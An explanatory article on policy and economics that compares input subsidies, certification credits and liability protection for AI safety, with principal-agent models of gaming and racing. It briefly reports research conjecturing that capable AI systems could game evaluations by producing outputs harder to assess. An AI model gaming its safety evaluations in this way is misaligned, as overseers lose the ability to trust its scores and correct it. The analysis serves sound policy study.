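# Paying for verified safety outcomes instead of safety spending in AI

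## What does it mean to pay for safety outcomes?

A government that wants AI developers to do more about safety can subsidize the work in two ways. An input payment depends on what a company spends. For example, a research tax credit returns a fixed share of every eligible dollar, regardless of the results. An outcome payment is made only after someone has measured or confirmed a result. The result might be a working safeguard (a technical or organizational measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm or being stolen), a passed audit or a fall in accidents.

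Public services have used outcome payments for years. *Payment by results* (2015), guidance from the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, gives examples from British programmes for unemployed people, troubled families and offenders. Supporters argue that the payer can specify what it wants, leave the method to the provider and spend less public money on activity that fails. But the provider carries the financial risk, because it spends first and may never be paid. The auditors add that the claimed benefits may not appear in practice.

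### Why a developer may spend too little

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, must supply all the engineers and computing time for a safety measure and accept later releases, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, calls effects on people outside a transaction externalities and gives pollution as the standard case. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm, of which only $6 million would fall on the developer. A developer that counts only its own losses would reject the safeguard, although society would gain $20 million overall. A subsidy of a little over $4 million would give the developer a financial reason to adopt it.

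According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have least reason to invest when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Its example is a system that helps someone make sexual images of a person without that person's consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm.

Courts can make the firm bear some of this cost. But responsibility for an AI harm is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users, and a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. Victims absorb the shortfall, according to an analysis in Lawfare. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the public about the harm its product will do, so a tax equal to the damage would deter it too little. As a hypothetical example, if the public puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100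 and the developer puts it at 1 in 1,000, the developer will give a bill due after the disaster a tenth of the weight it should.

Markets supply some safety on their own. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not capture the full value of a safer model. Tsoy applies the argument only to lower-impact errors, not to catastrophes.

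For catastrophes, racing widens the gap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. Three racing labs pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research effort. Raising the share of computing power that every lab gives to safety from 5 percent to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under the common rule. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. But if the model is roughly right about where the danger comes from, any subsidy for safety work would leave most of the problem in place, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up.

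*Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, estimates that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times as much in capability as in safety. This ratio suggests a shortfall in safety work but can't by itself establish how large it is, because training a large model might cost far more than making it safe even if developers paid for every harm they caused.

### How the money travels

A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill. A 20 percent credit on $100 million of eligible work is worth $20 million, but a company that owes no tax because it made a loss gets nothing that year unless the credit is refundable. A rebate returns part of the price to the buyer after a purchase, so it benefits the developer indirectly, through higher demand. An agency awards a grant for a particular project, often in instalments and often before the work begins.

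What the public is buying depends more on the payment basis, meaning the quantity or event that triggers the payment, than on the form of the payment, such as a tax credit or grant. A legislature can write a tax credit for research spending or for holding a certificate, which is an outside party's statement that a firm or system met a written standard on a given date. An agency can pay a grant up front or hold back the last instalment until test results come in.

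### The chain from spending to harm avoided

*The Green Book* separates inputs (workers, materials, buildings) from outputs (a road) and outcomes (easier travel, and later perhaps higher incomes). It calls for officials to set out a theory of change, the chain of cause and effect through which inputs are expected to produce outcomes. For AI safety, this chain has five steps, and a government can make payment depend on any of them.

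| Link | Evidence a payer can get | What moves it besides the developer's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Invoices, payroll, tax returns | Very little |
| Safeguards in place | Inspection | Available technology, suppliers |
| Certificate or test result | An auditor's statement, a score | The wording of the standard, the auditor's judgment |
| Fewer incidents | Incident records | Attackers, users, luck, willingness to report |
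| Harm avoided | An estimate | All of the above, and what would have followed an incident |

The public cares about the bottom row, not security spending for its own sake. But with each step down the table, the evidence gets weaker and outsiders have more influence over the result.

Medicine has faced this trade-off for decades. AHRQ's *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US agency for healthcare research, sorts measures into structure (does the hospital have electronic records?), process (did diabetic patients get their blood sugar tested?) and outcome (how many patients died after surgery?). Outcomes depend on many factors beyond a provider's control, the agency writes, even though they may look like the "gold standard". A hospital that takes sicker patients will have a higher death rate. Statisticians can adjust for this, but imperfectly, and most publicly reported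 measures are still process measures.

### One developer, link by link

A hypothetical frontier developer spends $100 million on protecting its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that encode what it can do. To explain why weights are worth stealing, RAND (2024), the US research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and can use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The company loses its investment, and the public may face a capable system controlled by hostile actors.

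A payer that sees the accounts learns that the company spent $100 million on purposes the rules count as security. To know what its own money bought, the payer also needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the program. *The Green Book* warns against assuming that nothing would have happened, because companies pursue their own aims without government help.

Suppose the developer would have spent $80 million of the $100 million anyway to guard its trade secrets. Additionality, the part of a result that would not have occurred without the payment, is then $20 million. A 20 percent credit on the full $100 million also costs $20 million, so the public pays a dollar for each extra dollar of security spending. Paying for a later step in the chain, such as a certificate, does not remove this problem, since the developer may have wanted the certificate anyway.

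**Safeguards.** The developer installs controls, such as interfaces that let staff run the model without being able to copy its weights. An inspector can confirm that the controls exist and are switched on, but it is harder to judge whether they cover the routes a thief would take. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack, so a developer could block 30 of them and still be exposed to the other eight.

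With a **certificate**, the payer learns that an outside party audited the developer against a written standard on a particular date and found that it complied. How much the payer learns about security depends on the standard. RAND set out five security levels, considering attackers from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun to turn the highest level, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, into written requirements. A pass at a low level doesn't establish whether the developer could withstand such attackers. Even at a high level, the inference that there will be fewer thefts rests more on informed judgment than on a count of thefts, because RAND drew its benchmarks largely from interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed significantly.

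An audit result is a leading indicator, a measure meant to predict harm before it happens. *Leading Indicators*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, contrasts these with lagging indicators, which count injuries and other events that have already happened. OSHA advises employers to use leading indicators to drive change and lagging indicators to check whether it worked.

**Incidents.** If a developer reports no theft of its model weights in a year, the payer learns only that nobody detected one. According to SecurityWeek, a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out. Even a year with no thefts is weak evidence of good security when thefts are rare. Suppose good controls cut the annual chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent. A well-protected developer would then have a 99 percent chance of a year without theft,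 compared with 95 percent for a poorly protected one. A payer that rewarded years without theft would pay both nearly every time.

Paying for harm avoided requires estimating the harm that would have followed if, for example, someone had stolen a model's weights. That harm depends on who took them, what the model could do and whether a comparable model was already free to download. Nobody can observe any of this for a theft that did not happen, so the estimate will reflect the assumptions of whoever made it.

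The National Audit Office lists the conditions that make a service suitable for payment by results. There should be data to set a baseline, a credible account of what would have happened otherwise, a clear way to attribute results to the provider and a fairly short wait between the work and the evidence. Failure should also be tolerable, because a payer will want closer control where failure could have dire consequences for public safety. Paying for the harm avoided by preventing weight theft meets few of these conditions. Paying for a certificate meets more of them, since an auditor can produce one within months and the developer largely controls whether it passes. Where baseline data are thin, the National Audit Office suggests tying a smaller part of the payment to results.

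### What rewards do to the measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are paid or otherwise rewarded for improving it. The economist Charles Goodhart originally made the point about monetary policy, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Once developers train on data that contain the test questions, or publish only their best scores, a score reflects the tuning more than the ability the test was meant to measure.

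*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats safety evaluations and training rewards as exposed to the same problem, but allows that the failures may not all have a single cause. Once an audit carried a payment, the developer with the $100 million budget would have an incentive to fund the controls on the auditor's checklist first and put off useful controls that weren't on it. Paying for inputs also creates bad incentives. A credit for safety research rewards a company for relabelling ordinary engineering as safety research, and Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls the difficulty of telling the two apart the most serious objection to such a subsidy.

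### What "outcome" usually means in AI proposals

AI policy proposals to pay for safety outcomes almost never pay for avoided harm itself. As an alternative to a research credit, Arbel proposes a tax reduction for customers who buy AI services that hold a safety certification, so the tax reduction depends on certification.

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which summarizes modelling work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, compares a subsidy for safety research with one that developers receive only if they can certify a threshold level of safety. It finds that the conditional subsidy can be significantly more effective. But the certifier in that model audits developers' spending plans and judges whether they will reach the threshold after receiving the subsidy. The certified "result" is therefore a forecast based on planned spending, which is much closer to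 the top of the chain than a measured result would be.

A certificate may well be the best available basis for payment, but the payer is buying a prediction, and so far these predictions are unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report* found in February 2026 that no standardized external audits of developers' safety frameworks yet existed, and that benchmark performance does not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. It describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A payment tied to those scores would have been about the same for both.

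## What have AI policy proposals offered to pay for?

In March 2025 the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25 percent tax credit for AI developers' research on safety and security. Under its *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer could claim the credit only if it spent more on this research than in the previous year, published its findings and kept a public safety policy up to date. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years. Axios reported that the group pressed Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package.

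The memo doesn't make clear whether the credit covers all eligible spending or only the increase. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's own explanation of the proposal, Haykel applies the 25 percent to the total. In his example, an imaginary developer spends $40 million on eligible research, which gives $10 million. The previous year's spending only determines whether the developer qualifies.

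If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, a $1 million increase would earn it $10 million from a credit on total spending, compared with $250,000 from a credit on the increase alone. The credit on total spending would make cuts expensive, because Matrix would lose all of it if its spending fell. But Matrix could collect a quarter of its safety budget every year by planning small increases, even if it had intended to spend that much anyway.

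Haykel then treats the $10 million as income on which Matrix owes no tax, which makes it a deduction rather than a credit. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, Matrix would save $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent. A true credit would save Matrix $10 million. For developers that lose money, Haykel suggests Congress could make the credit refundable or let them transfer it to another company.

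Either version would pay for inputs. Officials would check the developer's spending, confirm that it had published its research, and read its safety policy, but nobody would have to test a safeguard. Haykel argues that publication would let outsiders judge whether the research was meaningful. The eligible research covers eight areas, including fairness and human-AI collaboration, so a developer could qualify without doing anything about the theft of model weights or catastrophic misuse.

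The policy requirement may not change much either. The memo criticizes OpenAI for reportedly rushing its safety evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024 and finding after the launch that the model exceeded the company's own standards for harmful persuasion. OpenAI had already published a safety policy of the required kind at the time.

### The orphan drug model

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the US credit for orphan drugs, which treat diseases too rare to attract much investment. Arbel writes that drug companies already had plenty of money when Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He sees the same problem in AI, where OpenAI committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to its safety team but gave the team only 1 to 2 percent.

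AI safety research has no equivalent of the drug regulator that eventually decides whether an orphan drug works. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept this, according to Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed a 2025 draft of their article. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. They would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as testing models against attack, and refine the categories as the field matures.

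Companies could still relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), a summary of the draft, proposes that the IRS use its experience judging research claims, require detailed documentation and adopt industry benchmarks as they emerge. Arbel's 2026 essay argues that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would gain them little and could damage their reputations.

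That is a fair reason to doubt that the credit would speed up capability research, but a weaker reason to doubt that companies would relabel existing work, because relabelling doesn't require them to divert any money. At a 25 percent rate, a developer that reclassified $100 million of work already under way would collect $25 million and pay only for the paperwork. The IRS's experience would help it establish that the work took place and counted as research, but deciding whether the work made a model safer or merely more capable takes different expertise.

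*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, considers letting companies deduct an extra 50 percent of a safety researcher's salary from their taxable income. Its author is unconvinced, partly because such incentives reward spending rather than safety. A breakthrough in capabilities could also be worth orders of magnitude more than the tax saving, so labs might claim the deduction without increasing their safety budgets. And if skilled researchers are scarcer than money, the tax break may not produce much more good research. The author suggests a minimum level of spending as a partial remedy. This could lead labs to spend more on safety than they otherwise would, but the government would still be rewarding spending rather than results.

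### A tax break for customers

Arbel's "AI Safety Usage Credit" is an outcome payment that reduces taxes for customers of certified AI services. His example is 10 percent per token, for both businesses and individuals. The certificate would cover properties such as resistance to attack, safeguards against autonomous misuse and how well outsiders can understand the model's reasoning. Arbel concedes that comprehensive criteria may not exist yet. He would begin with "common sense" requirements and update them once or twice a year.

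This credit would cost the public nothing until a developer passed, and it would reach foreign developers that sell to American customers. Arbel says US tax advantages for energy-efficient products led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign what they sold.

But the cost of the credit would depend on sales. If customers spent $10 billion a year on certified services, a 10 percent credit would cost $1 billion, whether the developers had spent $5 million or $500 million on meeting the standard. Once every large developer held the certificate, none would have a price advantage over the others, yet the government would keep paying. The credit would also make AI cheaper to use, and wider use could expose more people to whatever risks the certificate missed.

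Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would pair both credits with penalties, including recapture of tax benefits from developers whose systems prove unsafe.

### Legal protection as the reward

Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits in Tsoy's model, but the government has to fund them. Several US state legislatures have considered offering companies some protection from liability instead, an idea that Fathom, a US nonprofit, has promoted. In the scheme that Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes, a company qualifies by volunteering for certification and showing an independent verification organization that it meets a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety.

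Ohio's House Bill 628, for example, would have the state attorney general license the verifiers, according to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), written for the state legislature. Each verifier would have to name the risks it covers and set measurable outcome metrics, with baselines and targets. If a verified system later injured someone or damaged property through one of those risks, the court would start by presuming that the company was not liable.

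To overturn the presumption, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. They would have to show that the company had done something on a specified list and that this had caused the injury. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks and failing to make a correction the verifier had ordered, but not ordinary carelessness. A House committee held three hearings on the bill in March 2026, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists none since.

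California legislators started with a similar offer and dropped it. An early version of Senate Bill 813 would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its system was certified at the time of the injury, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The official digest of the final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, doesn't mention this presumption. A state agency has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating verifiers, and a companion law creates a registry of AI auditors. Companies can already seek outside audits voluntarily, according to CIO Dive. California is therefore building a system of verifiers without offering developers a legal reward for good results.

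Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot program in May 2026 that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers. The pilot will last four years, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. Fathom says companies that pass verification gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, but that phrase doesn't specify how much weight a court must give the verification. Fathom also says legislators put similar language into two bills. The governor signed one of them, Senate Bill 5, according to the June announcement *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026). Connecticut appears to be the first state to attach a legal benefit to passing an AI safety check.

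Virginia has so far ordered only a study of verification organizations. Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Illinois will require large developers to commission an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

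Legal protection is worth the most to the companies that face the most liability. A developer with a 2 percent chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit has an expected cost of $10 million a year. If verification halved that chance, the protection would be worth $5 million a year to that developer, but only $500,000 to one with a tenth of the risk. Injured people whose claims would otherwise have succeeded bear the cost.

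Protection from liability also gives companies less reason to be careful, so the trade makes sense only if verification prevents more harm than the threat of those lawsuits would have. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned in September 2026 that a poorly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. As an example of weak design, it cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

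*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a legal reward for companies that admit problems, modelled on existing rules in other fields. A company that discovered a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and fixed it could receive a reduced penalty or immunity, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. Under the Ohio bill, a company would instead earn protection by passing.

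### Contracts, insurance and pay for verifiers

Governments could also favour safer developers when buying AI. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies showing safety leadership priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. He does not specify what a company would have to show to qualify. The value of the reward would depend on how much the developer hoped to sell to the government, so it might do little for a company whose customers are mostly private.

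An insurer could reward safety without new legislation by charging a certified developer a lower premium. It would lose its own money if the certificate proved worthless, so it would have a strong reason to examine the standard closely. But the discount would reflect only the losses the policy covers. With a policy limit of $100 million, the insurer would lose no more from a $50 billion catastrophe than from a $100 million accident.

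Other proposals would reward the verifier. *Both eyes open* (2023) examines markets in which private regulators oversee AI companies, and compares two ways for a government to pay those regulators. With a bounty, a regulator earns money for each unsafe company it catches. This could attract regulators while unsafe behaviour is common, but their income would dwindle as companies improved. With a "vigilant incentive", the government pays every regulator at the start and takes the money back if it discovers wrongdoing at a company the regulator was responsible for.

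Ohio's bill would put verifiers under similar pressure. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had approved caused a material harm of the type the verifier was licensed to prevent, though the bill allows a chance to fix the problem first. The verifier's business would therefore depend partly on whether the systems it approved caused harm, even though the developer's legal protection would depend on a certificate.

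### Has anyone enacted a tax benefit for passing an AI audit?

No jurisdiction is known to have enacted such a tax incentive. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* (2025) asks forecasters whether either country will do so nationally before 2029. When the question opened in September 2025, no such legislation had advanced beyond a proposal. The state measures of 2026 set up verifiers, order studies, require audits or offer help in court, and their published summaries mention no tax benefit for passing a safety check.

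| Proposal | Payment basis | Verifier | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation: 25% research credit | Spending, if higher than the year before | Treasury and IRS | Proposed to Congress in 2025 |
| Eyal-Cohen and Arbel: research credit | Spending | IRS | Academic proposal |
| Eyal-Cohen and Arbel: customer credit | Certificate | Certifier not yet specified | Academic proposal |
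| Arbel: procurement priority | "Safety leadership", not yet defined | Not specified | Proposed in an essay |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*: reduced penalties | Violation found, disclosed and fixed | Audit process | Research proposal |
| Ohio HB 628: presumption against liability | Verification in force at the time of injury | Organizations licensed by the attorney general | In committee; last listed hearing in March 2026 |
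| Connecticut pilot: evidentiary support in lawsuits | Verification | Up to five state-approved organizations | Governor signed SB 5 by June 2026 |
| California SB 813: no reward in the final digest | None | Organizations designated by a state agency | Signed in September 2026; agency must act by January 2028 |

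## When does paying for results beat paying for effort in theory?

Economists study incentive pay as a contract between a principal, who pays, and an agent, who does the work. The principal usually can't see how hard the agent tries. Paying for results works perfectly when the agent has a single task, the principal can measure its value exactly, and luck doesn't affect the outcome. The agent then keeps working as long as another hour of work is worth more to the principal than an hour off is worth to the agent. AI safety work meets none of these conditions. It has many parts, tests capture only some of them, and attackers and luck affect the outcome.

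### When a bonus covers only part of the job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer has a good measure of some of their output. One of their examples is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the test measured basic skills perfectly.

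Their proof uses the example of a home renovation. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done without it is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. On a fixed fee, the contractor doesn't mind how those hours are divided between speed and detail, and so follows the owner's wishes. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, however small, the contractor earns more by moving every hour from detail to speed, and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

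This result is so stark because the contractor finds an hour of either task equally burdensome. More generally, the bonus for a measured task should be smaller when an unmeasured task competes for the same time, and larger when doing one task makes the other easier. For example, blocking attacks on an auditor's list competes with investigating a model's unexplained behaviour, because engineers who spend the month on the first can't spend it on the second. Better records of what staff do with model weights might help with both, so a payer could reward them with less worry about drawing effort away from other work.

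A fixed fee makes less sense for an AI developer than for a renovation contractor. Even without a safety bonus, the developer earns money from more capable models, which gives it a reason to neglect safety work of every kind. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can also encourage a task by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. Employers do this when they restrict outside work by staff whose performance is hard to measure. In AI, this would mean reducing what a developer gains from racing to build more capable models.

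Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the most easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. A government could apply this by paying developers for audited safeguards while funding open-ended safety research through grants to universities.

### A score that developers can game

A developer might also raise its score in ways that benefit nobody. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. A measure is distorted when the actions that raise it differ from the actions the principal values.

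A special case of a model in Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) shows how much harm distortion can do. A developer chooses how much effort to put into real safety, *a*, and how much to direct only at the test, *g*. Its total cost is (a² + g²)/2, so each extra unit of either costs more than the last. Society gains *a*. The payer sees only the score, a + kg, and offers a bonus of *b* per point. Here *k* is the number of points that a unit of test-directed effort adds.

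1. The developer earns b(a + kg) and pays (a² + g²)/2. Another unit of real effort earns *b* and costs *a*, so the developer stops at a = b. Another unit of test-directed effort earns *kb* and costs *g*, so it stops at g = kb.
2. The bonus moves money from the public to the developer, so it cancels out for society as a whole. The net gain is a − (a² + g²)/2, which equals b − b²(1 + k²)/2.
3. This gain is largest when b = 1/(1 + k²), and it is then 1/(2(1 + k²)).

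| k | Best bonus | Real safety effort | Test-directed effort | Score | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |

The easier it is to game the score, the weaker the incentive should be. Real safety effort falls from 1 to 0.2 across the rows while the score stays at 1, so the payer can't tell from the score how much safety it has bought.

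Setting the bonus too high can do harm even when test scores look good. A payer that wrongly believed nobody could game the test would set the bonus at 1. If *k* were 1, the net gain would be zero. If *k* were 2, the developer would score 5 and the program would look successful, but society would lose 1.5. Any bonus more than twice the best one does more harm than offering no bonus.

A score that has tracked real safety closely in the past can still be a poor basis for payment, as Gibbons explains, drawing on Baker's work. A company's earnings and share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager paid on earnings will still neglect long-term investment. Similarly, newer AI models might do better on a safety test for one reason and be safer for another. The payer needs to know what developers will do to raise the score once money depends on it.

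The value of *k* may also change over time. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a sufficiently capable AI system could produce outputs that are harder to assess, weakening the evaluation faster than evaluators could improve it. If so, *k* would rise with capability, and the best bonus would be smallest for the most capable models.

### Paying for luck

Baker's other property, risk, matters because a developer doesn't fully control its results. Suppose two developers take equal care and a state-backed group attacks only one. A payment based on incidents would reward the developer that wasn't attacked for its luck. A company that dislikes uncertain income will want compensation for bearing that risk, which makes a strong incentive more expensive.

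Let *V* be the developer's aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the luck in its score. The best bonus in the gaming model is then 1/(1 + k² + V). When *k* is 1, raising *V* from 0 to 1 lowers the bonus from 0.5 to 0.33 and the net gain from 0.25 to 0.17. Gaming and luck both lower the bonus by adding to the denominator. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise note that a measure the agent can manipulate may require exactly the same incentives as a noisy one.

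It is unclear how large *V* is for companies. Gibbons suggests that risk aversion might matter less for firms than for individuals. If risk aversion mattered a lot, contracts should have weaker incentives in more uncertain settings, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reviews studies of executive pay, sharecropping and franchising that do not reliably show this. A large frontier developer could probably absorb the loss of a safety payment, but a start-up that had borrowed to build the safeguard might not survive it.

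### A spending subsidy in the same model

We have assumed so far that the developer gains nothing from safety except the bonus. In that case, a subsidy that covered only part of its safety spending would achieve nothing, because the developer would still lose money on every unit of safety effort. An outcome payment would lead the developer to make some effort.

Paying for effort can beat paying for results if the developer has its own reasons to care about safety. Suppose it receives 20 percent of the benefit, the same share as a developer that would bear $6 million of a $30 million harm. Without a subsidy, it would choose real safety effort of 0.2, for a net gain of 0.18. If the government paid 80 percent of the cost, the developer would bear a fifth of the cost and receive a fifth of the benefit, so it would choose the best possible effort, 1, for a net gain of 0.5. It would also have no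 reason to game a test, because no money would depend on one. The best outcome payment would produce a net gain of only 0.34 if *k* were 1 and 0.24 if *k* were 2.

However, the 80 percent subsidy does this well only if officials can recognize safety spending, because ordinary engineering relabelled as safety work would also earn 80 cents on the dollar. A lower rate makes relabelling less profitable but also buys less safety. At 25 percent, the rate that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, the developer would choose an effort of about 0.27, for a net gain of 0.23. That is slightly less than the outcome payment achieves even when *k* is 2.

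The case for paying for results is therefore strongest when the developer has little reason of its own to want them, officials can't easily tell safety spending from other spending, and the score is hard to game. If a developer already wants a safeguard to protect its trade secrets and the invoices are easy to check, sharing the cost may work better.

### When developers are racing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model several developers competing to build a new AI system. Each one buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its expected payoff is

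σq − (1 − σ)d − rX

Here *q* is the developer's chance of winning the race, which equals its share of the developers' total performance. The probability that nobody causes a disaster is σ, the product of the developers' individual chances of avoiding one. The developer buys an amount *X* of computing power at a price *r*, and a disaster costs it *d*. Winning is worth 1 unless there is a disaster.

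A made-up example shows why developers might cut corners. Two identical developers each have an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, so σ, the chance that both avoid one, is 0.64. Each has an even chance of winning, would lose 0.5 in a disaster and spends 0.1 on computing power, for a payoff of 0.04. If one moves computing power from safety to performance, its chance of winning rises to 60 percent and its own chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 75 percent. Its payoff rises to 0.06, while its rival's falls to −0.06. If the rival does the same, both payoffs end up at about −0.04 and σ falls to 0.56. Both developers are then worse off than at the start, but neither would gain by returning to its old plan alone.

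Cheaper computing power may make this worse. In the model, safety can become more expensive as performance rises. If that effect is strong enough, developers that can afford more safety and more performance end up with less safe systems.

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reports that threshold subsidies cost less than input subsidies and produce more safety. The advantage extends to penalties for developers that miss the threshold. In the example above, a penalty of 0.03 for cutting safety would keep both developers on their original plans, so neither would have to pay it. The researchers suggest that developers might even prefer severe penalties if these assured them that their competitors would not cut corners.

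But the model assumes that an auditor can tell from spending plans how safe a developer will be, which is equivalent to setting *k* to zero in the gaming model. The threshold subsidy also covers all of a certified developer's spending, including spending on performance, so if the auditor were wrong, the public would be paying for part of the race.

Rewarding whichever developer seems most responsible is a different policy and can backfire. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a post that uses the same payoff formula, treats a developer as safety-conscious if it expects to lose more in a disaster. In most of the cases it examines, safety is higher when that developer pays more for computing power than its competitors do. Helping the cautious developer often leads its rivals to take more risks to keep up, instead of giving up. Jensen and colleagues define safety-consciousness as believing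 that safety is expensive. They find that subsidizing a much more cautious developer typically helps, while subsidizing a slightly more cautious one often reduces safety. Arbel's proposed procurement preference for "safety leadership" could also reduce safety if it gave a small advantage to a developer only slightly more careful than the rest.

Rewards may also affect how fast developers move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found several scenarios in which rewarding developers for following safety measures kept their choices safe and sped up development. They count the extra speed as a benefit, but it would be a danger in Gan's model of racing labs, where labs give up part of any safety improvement to go faster. In that model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the probability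 of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs didn't speed up. Because they respond by putting more computing power into capability research, it falls only to 66 percent.

### Companies that build on a developer's model

Frontier developers sell to other companies, which also spend money on safety. In Tsoy's model of a language model supplier and its business customers, a subsidy to the supplier can replace what the customers would have spent. Suppose travel agencies want 10 units of safety training in their chatbots. The supplier provides 4 and the agencies add 6. If a subsidy leads the supplier to provide 7, the agencies cut theirs to 3 and the total stays at 10. A subsidy to the agencies would raise the total. A subsidy to the supplier raises it only when the supplier does so much that the agencies add nothing.

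Tsoy also considers audits that enforce a minimum level of safety. A minimum below what companies would have reached anyway changes nothing. A higher one increases investment, but if it is too strict, the supplier may leave the market or its customers may stop using the model. Fines for accidents also increase investment. Audits and fines don't require subsidies, but they reduce profits and might slow adoption.

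These results assume that enforcement is perfect and that audits do not distort what companies invest in, which rules out the gaming problem. The model also excludes catastrophic risk.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak minimum standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the companies that adapt a model. The original developer leaves more of the safety work to those companies because it knows they must meet the standard. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes it to simplifications in the earlier model, which has a stylized cost function and does not directly model competition between the adapting companies. If the effect is real and a government paid hospitals or banks for certified AI applications, the developer of the underlying model might do less. Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable standards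 for both the developer and the adapting companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can count on the other to contribute.

### A pass mark or a payment per point

A certificate usually has a pass mark, so a payment tied to it is all or nothing. The government could instead pay for each point of improvement. In the gaming model with *k* equal to 1, a bonus of 0.5 per point produces a score of 1 and costs the government 0.5, but the work costs the developer only 0.25. A single payment of just over 0.25 for reaching a score of 1 would therefore buy the same work for about half the money. It would not reduce gaming, because the cheapest way to reach that score is still to split effort equally between real safety and the test.

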